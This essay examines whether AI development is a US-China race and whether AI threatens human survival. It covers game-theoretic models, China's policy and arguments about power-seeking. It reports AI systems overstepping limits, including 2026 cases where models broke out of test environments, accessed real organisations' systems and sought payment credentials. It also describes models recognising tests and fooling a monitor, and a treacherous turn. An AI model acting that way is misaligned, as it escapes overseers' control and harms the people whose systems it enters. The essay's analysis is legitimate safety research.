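Work had a chance to turn the warning into policy as vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its 2021 *Final Report* combined the economic and military versions of the race into a national strategy. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners wanted to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to stay at least two generations ahead of China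 in advanced chips. Unlike Allen and Husain, they favoured tighter export controls.

They supported some safeguards rather than treating them all as delays, partly for the practical reason that officers will not use systems they distrust. They wanted people affected by government AI to have a means of redress, and proposed seeking commitments from Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But they rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor, at the time, in American interests.

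In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner recast the race as one for superintelligence, which he argued would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought the free world's survival was at stake. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He also expected the US government to have its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later compared the forecasts with events and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected the government to tighten security, but it loosened export controls.

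Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress on China, asked for something similar. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opens by urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the project that built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It proposed long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority in the Pentagon's system for filling orders.

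The proposal gave little detail. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* that it was critical for the United States to be first, but the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist's response on the day of publication, called the evidence "threadbare". A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a plainer request for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

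### America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", is the fullest official statement of the race frame. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser.

America's AI Action Plan mainly argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The ecosystem includes chips, models and applications, so winning means that other countries build on American products. The race it describes is primarily economic, with military benefits. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, although the congressional commission had made pursuing AGI its first recommendation eight months earlier. The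 introduction refers only to competitors, but later pages name China.

Most of the obstacles it identifies are domestic. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio want agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, began under President Joe Biden. To build data centres faster, they would exempt some from detailed environmental review and open federal land. They note that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. They also cite Trump's earlier order declaring a national energy emergency, which comes close to what securitisation theorists mean by an exceptional measure.

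Abroad, the plan has two conflicting aims. It calls for the government to sell complete packages of American AI, from hardware to applications, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance, because customers it turns away will buy from rivals. It also calls for the government to deny advanced chips to adversaries, use location checks to catch smuggling, extend export controls to the components of chip-making machines, and threaten tariffs against allies who supply what America withholds. The plan thus follows Allen and Husain's warning about lost markets for friendly countries and the opposite reasoning for China. The distinction is coherent, but American chips become harder to track as they sell more widely.

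The plan's signatories take some dangers seriously. They concede that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they propose research on controlling AI and tests of whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They even propose one mandatory measure, which would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. They justify these measures mainly by national security. They give less weight to concerns from the ethics-and-rights frame. The plan includes action on deepfakes, but it also instructs the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

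It is unclear what would count as winning. The White House compares the contest to the space race, a comparison that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had expressly rejected. The space race had a recognisable end when Americans landed on the moon. But in the plan's opening quotation, Trump calls for the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance. Because a lead can always be lost, the argument against delay would be as strong after ten years of American success as it was in 2025.

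### Accelerationism

Accelerationists think regulation is itself the danger, because it postpones the benefits of technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. If China gave up AI, much of the case for a race would no longer hold, but accelerationists would have the same reason to oppose regulation.

Cautious officials will tend to delay products too much. If a regulator approves a harmful product, the victims can be identified and may sue, but if it delays a useful one, the people who would have benefited usually never find out, so they don't complain. The reply to this argument is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A court can compensate people whom a hiring program rejected unfairly, but compensation is of little use after an engineered epidemic.

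Accelerationists and supporters of the race frame agree about domestic rules, and the Trump administration has drawn on both. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes Kratsios blaming a hostile regulatory regime for holding back American energy, and Sacks wanting to "let the private sector cook". The two camps agree less when winning requires a strong state. Export controls stop companies from selling to willing customers, and a Manhattan Project for AI would put the government in charge of development. Schmidt and Work expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

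Rules do not always slow a technology down. The White House itself lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt AI.

### The dangers of racing

In 2026 Trump still summed up the contest with the words "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote him and reply that a race to AGI or superintelligence is dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose it. The race might also cause a war, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. If a state feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, it might be quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. Finally, the winner might lose control of the AI it had built.

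A supporter could reply that all three are reasons to want a large lead. A model by Stafford and colleagues, described by Hatz, offers some support for this, since closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in it. But the security dilemma applies here too, because the rival may respond by speeding up as well, which would leave the lead as narrow as before.

Trying to win the AI race first and negotiate afterwards has a discouraging precedent in nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable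 to the other.

Much therefore depends on the third premise, that the rival will not stop. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could give China a reason to start racing.

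## Does calling AI a race make it one?

Talk of an AI race could give China a reason to race even before any American crash programme begins, if officials in Beijing believe it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early statement of this argument, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of talking as though one were under way, and argued that such talk could help start one.

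Calling AI a race can make it one even if nobody lies or wants a fight. For example, an American senator who says that the country must dominate AI may only want a bigger research budget. An official in Beijing, who cannot see that motive, could take the speech as a plan for domination and advise the government to hurry. American analysts could then see China hurrying and conclude that the senator was right.

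The American atomic bomb programme is the best-known case of a country racing against a rival that was barely competing. Fear of a Nazi bomb helped to drive the programme, but Germany never came close to building one. Allied investigators established this in late 1944, but the Americans carried on, and their success gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build its own. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that countries have less to fear from falling behind in AI than from rushing out unsafe systems because they believe they are in a race. Errors are especially likely just after a new capability arrives, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) warns that intense security competition can push states to deploy a technology before that period has passed.

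### A game with two countries

Game theory can describe the mechanism precisely. Suppose two countries each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for one country under three views of what is at stake.

| | Ordinary rivalry | Defeat means subjection | Racing risks catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
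| **You race alone** | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| **You hold back alone** | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| **Holding back pays if the chance that the rival does so is above** | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0 |

In an ordinary rivalry, if the rival holds back with probability q, a side that holds back earns 4q on average, and a side that races earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 2/3.

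Suppose a government puts q, the chance that the other country holds back, at 75 percent. It expects a payoff of 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. Then the other country's president promises to win whatever it takes. Neither country's preferences change, but the government lowers its estimate of q to 60 percent, so it now expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. It starts to race, the other country sees this and races too, and both end up with 2 instead of 4.

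Talk of subjection also affects the audience at home. If losing means living under the rival's rule, holding back is worth 4q − 6(1 − q), or 10q − 6, which is more than the 2 + q from racing only when q is above 8/9. A government that was 75 percent sure its rival would hold back would now race, although its opinion of the rival had not changed. A speech about an authoritarian victory can therefore make a race more likely both by alarming the rival and by raising the level of trust the speaker's own country needs before it will hold back.

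Talk of catastrophe has the opposite effect. Suppose any race could end in disaster for everyone, and let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Racing is then worth −q − 6(1 − q), or 5q − 6, while holding back is worth 10q − 6. Holding back is better at any q above zero, because if the rival races, the payoff is −6 either way. But this result is sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If a government expected −5 from racing alongside its rival and −6 from falling behind, holding back would be better only if q were above 1/6.

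All three columns assume that a country would rather have both sides hold back than win alone, and much depends on that assumption. If winning an ordinary rivalry alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would earn 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from holding back, however much a country trusts its rival. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which speeches make no difference because each side races whatever it believes about the other. A government that really wants dominance, the stated aim of the White House's 2025 plan, may be in that position.

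### How much fear does restraint require?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model, in which two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose two evenly matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. By the paper's formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if leaders think a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust, so rhetoric could affect it.

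The two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A state with a long lead may find it rational to pause, although its rival may then race to catch up. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain, and a 2026 article in Lawfare argues that the commercial prize, at least, is modest because AI products have few of the network effects that let the first company in a market keep it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks, when added to a model of the race, could create conditions for cooperation.

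Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control of AI has grown since 2023, but they think there is little room for a pause now. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Such models leave out a lot. Countries decide repeatedly, and can retaliate or make amends. They can slow down without stopping, and the loser of a race can keep building. Leaders may care more about winning elections than about the national interest in twenty years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and also that two governments that both preferred to pause might be unable to check on each other. A frightened country might also do something other than race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns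 that China could act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously.

Describing AI as a race between the United States and China also leaves out companies. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) thinks the race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. On either account, American companies might keep racing even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely.

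A game also cannot show that speeches change q. Officials know that politicians exaggerate, and may pay more attention to what a rival does than to what it says. The United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the country has not been racing consistently.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than the 2018 paper in *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

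Chinese policy documents give him considerable support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as it would need to do for a state project to build AGI. Its economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI". Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing along other dimensions of progress, which he identifies in Transformer as efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

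The writer of the Transformer article has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Some of the academic work overlaps too, since the philosopher Leonard Dung is an author of both the model of a pause and Rendall and colleagues' article. But anyone can check the Chinese documents, and it would be odd to prepare a whole country for a race to superintelligence without telling the officials who have to run it. Still, the documents could not rule out a secret programme.

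Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. The blogger jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To the blogger, these companies seem to take human-level AI seriously but not yet to think much about anything far beyond it. Money still limits them. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

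An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in the same month that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The warning's effect on a race is hard to predict. In Roussel and colleagues' model, leaders become more willing to pause as they fear superintelligence more, but more willing to race as they grow surer that it is possible.

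Chinese state media reject the race metaphor when they address foreigners. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published after the September summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation. A country that is behind has an interest in spreading this message, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, may be more revealing. It reports Chinese experts arguing that the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who want to press on both aim to contain China. If officials in Beijing agree, they could see even a sincere American offer of restraint as an attempt to gain an advantage.

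The critics' two main claims, that calling AI a race helps make it one and that China is not racing to superintelligence, are in some tension. American officials have warned of an AI race for about a decade, and in 2024 a congressional commission asked for a new Manhattan Project. If China is still not racing, these warnings have not yet produced the race they describe. The critics can reply that such effects take time, and that the recent talk from Chinese companies could be the beginning. But nobody has shown that American rhetoric caused that talk, and Chinese engineers can see for themselves what the technology does.

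The most direct evidence that race talk has an effect is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. It was only one remark, but it suggests that race talk could help create a race by weakening people on the other side who favour restraint.

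### Distillation and the narrowing gap

Chinese models have come closer to the best American ones, and American officials blame copying. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A developer distils a stronger model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

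Sources disagree about how much of the progress comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique, and in August a China Daily editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), accused the Americans of distilling Chinese models themselves.

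If the American accusation is right, it shows that Chinese companies want good models cheaply, but not that they want to reach superintelligence first, because a developer that uses distillation, or learning from a rival's answers, is following the rival. Distillation fits a policy of spreading useful AI through the economy at least as well as it fits a race. Still, a follower a few months behind could decide to overtake, so an American planner would be unwise to rely on China's present intentions alone. The dispute also lowers trust whoever is right, since a government that thinks its rival is stealing from it is unlikely to expect the rival to hold back.

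### The realist reply

Realists hold that states compete because no higher authority can protect them. They think the critics have cause and effect reversed, and that the United States and China would be rivals over AI even if nobody had ever called it a race. Both have nuclear weapons, they disagree about Taiwan, and neither can know what the other will want in ten years, so each has to watch what the other can do. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, places AI at the forefront of the fiercest "Thucydidean rivalry" in history, a reference to Thucydides, the Greek historian who traced a war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, conceding that race talk also reflects real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

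Many who favour racing also say that China would race whatever the United States did. *counter considerations on ai arms races* observes that people often treat the assumptions behind the race as background instead of examining each one. The assumption about China deserves scrutiny, because countries can be rivals without racing to build every weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972, although they were enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but finds such certainty implausible and argues that deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent's choice.

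Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its research on keeping AI under control, even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, Americans gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. Sharing safety research could likewise protect both countries and signal that the United States does not want a race. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a rival, whereas permissive action links do not improve a weapon's performance.

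## What does it mean to treat AI as a threat to human survival?

Sharing safety research with a rival makes sense only if the technology threatens both countries. People who frame AI as a catastrophic risk believe that it does, and that it would matter little whether an American or a Chinese laboratory caused the catastrophe.

### Why a machine might resist its makers

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070.

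1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at work that confers power, such as science or military strategy. It will make plans and understand what power over people would let it do.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look worth using.
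4. Some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Six claims, each 60 percent likely, would together be about 5 percent likely, which was Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021. A year later he had raised it to more than 10 percent. A sceptic can lower the total by arguing that any one claim is less likely, but even a 5 percent risk is far higher than anyone would accept from a nuclear power station.

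Much depends on the third claim, and small programs already show how unintended aims arise. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, retells several cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One program was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

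Such mistakes become dangerous in a system that can plan, because power helps with almost any aim. Money and computing power are useful whether the aim is to cure cancer or to collect keys, and a system can do neither if it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". It would give a system a reason to resist correction even without malice or consciousness.

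Testing might not reveal that an AI is dangerous. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. Carlsmith reports a primitive parallel. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so his program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over.

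### Three versions of the danger

| | Loss of control | Deliberate misuse | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | AI pursues aims nobody gave it and prevents people from correcting it | Somebody uses obedient AI to kill or subjugate others | AI takes over work and decisions until institutions no longer need people |
| **Which humans intend harm** | None | The user | None |
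| **Typical remedies** | Research on making AI follow its makers' intentions, safety tests, limits on the most capable systems | Safeguards in models, checks on users, tighter control of dangerous materials | Human decisions by law in some areas, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic institutions |

A remedy for one version of the threat can fail against another or make it worse. If researchers found a way to make AI obey every instruction, they would largely solve the problem of control, but the AI would also obey terrorists. Misuse is the least speculative of the three versions, at least on a small scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted operations including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

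In the gradual version of the threat, people lose influence without an AI rebelling or anyone using it maliciously. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some states rely on oil revenue, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might keep the vote and even grow richer while losing any real influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outbid them.

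Each step could look sensible at the time, because a company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that held back would fall behind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the remedy after AI leaves the laboratory, in how society adopts it and whether people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

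Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out politics. They contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that make them better, as though people would lose their influence without striking, forming new parties or revolting. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and voters who might stop them. Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but it is harder to say whether they would do so before they lost the means. He also thinks the conflict itself could be very disruptive.

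### From a philosopher's book to a call for prohibition

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide audience. Even O'Sullivan's hostile essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework. Bostrom also foresaw the public argument, in a story where automated vehicles crash, engineers improve them, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. By the time that conclusion stops being true, those who still doubt it have a long record of false alarms.

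Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs before asking, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It has 31,810 signatures. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect most AI research or products already on the market.

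Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked for much less in a one-sentence statement, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

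The third text, Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, went furthest. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as a shared principle rather than a detailed policy. The principle is that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

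Its supporters were politically much more varied. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, along with a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. He names none of the company heads who had signed in 2023. The institute's web pages give different numbers of signatures, with 71,390 on one and 134,015 on another.

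The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went beyond the results when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, but people who want regulation may also want to win the race.

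### Who has to prove what

For many products, a government has to show that something is dangerous before it can stop the sale. This works fairly well when people can learn from accidents. Carlsmith points out that aircraft and rockets became safer through crashes, each of which did limited harm. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory keeps spreading. He thinks a power-seeking AI would be more like the virus, but would also try to defeat the people containing it.

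Suppose that delaying a new AI system for a year would deprive society of 1 unit of benefits, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the year's research would remove the risk. Releasing the system now is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident from tests alone that the chance is that low, the developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a catastrophic failure. If the system could recognise a test, those trials would be weak evidence of how it would behave after release.

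Supporters conclude that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build or release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. The pause letter's signers wanted safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. For precedent, they cited the OECD's AI principles, which set the much weaker requirement that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the 2025 statement more modestly, as a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that admit a significant chance of human extinction.

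A developer might never be able to prove that a system is safe. If a dangerous system would also behave well in tests, passing them is not enough. The developer would need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, which researchers can do only in part. Supporters of requiring proof see that as a reason to wait. Accelerationists reply that patients will die waiting for cures, and that their deaths are also irreversible. But a delayed cure would still help later patients, which would be impossible after extinction.

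### Is it all speculation?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and few considered who would own the infrastructure or how society would react. The criticism seems fair to those papers. But the search covered only journal databases and ended in September 2024, so it left out books such as Bostrom's and reports such as Carlsmith's, whose argument doesn't depend on consciousness.

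An older objection was that AI might stop improving. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), O'Shaughnessy stressed that chatbots made up facts and could not cope with unfamiliar events, and that more data and computing power would not necessarily bring further progress. This objection now looks weak, because by 2026 models were working alone on difficult security exercises for 10 to 34 hours.

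Thorstad's objection would apply even if AI became powerful. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would therefore seek power, and that it would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone defending the third claim would have to show that advanced AI would lack any comparable restraint.

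Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Roughly, they take the values an agent places on different outcomes and shuffle them. If there is one way to be switched off and five ways to carry on, a random shuffle puts the highest value on being switched off only one time in six, so most possible agents would prefer to carry on. Thorstad replies that training does not pick values at random. A decent person who meets an old woman at a crossing is unlikely to harm her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

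### The incidents of 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking fairly strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world examples. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with a Claude model in August. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. In September it disclosed a fourth case of its own, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

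In Anthropic's four cases, testers had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and the testers had deliberately left off the usual safeguards. The company first called the three July cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and that they pursued the task recklessly.

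Researchers reran the most serious case with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model flagged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

The incidents give some support to Thorstad's second claim, that agents will seek power because it is useful. One model needed to pay for a service and looked for money and payment credentials, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. The incidents give little support to his third claim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide their actions. However, it was judging its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

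They count more strongly against one of Thorstad's reasons for optimism. He asked the OpenAI model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when carrying out a task. Anthropic reports that another Claude model took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier describing the practice as unethical.

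The worry about testing has also become much less hypothetical. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. One kind of automated monitor would have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. In a later reconstruction, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. The lower rate is encouraging, but the newer models took the action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

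### Warnings as advertising

O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from the people building AI systems. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, that investors should pay accordingly, and that only a responsible firm like itself should build it. He adds that the warnings distract from present harms.

The charge that these warnings are self-interested best fits the one-sentence statement of May 2023, because it asked nothing specific of the executives who signed it. The charge fits the other two texts badly, since a pause would have stopped the companies' most important work and a prohibition would outlaw the product that several of them say they are trying to build. Hinton left Google before he began warning about AI, and a retired admiral or an evangelical pastor has no AI model to sell. A self-interested warning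 can also be true. Anthropic cites its incidents as a reason to pace the development of frontier AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the same case in essays. Outsiders can judge that case by reading the transcript the company released.

### Emergency powers and large firms

If the survival of humanity is at stake, almost any measure can seem proportionate. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the existential-risk manifesto they studied favoured strict international control and an "off switch" for AI development, and they argue that such views push governments towards centralised power. O'Shaughnessy worried that leaders would move decisions into security forums, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries are not represented. He also warned that licences for training advanced models would burden small companies and open-source developers much more than the largest firms, which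 can afford the lawyers.

The frame can also lead to ordinary legislation aimed at large AI companies. SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests and made these companies legally liable. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The pause letter's signers said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI's development, and the 2025 statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban it calls for.

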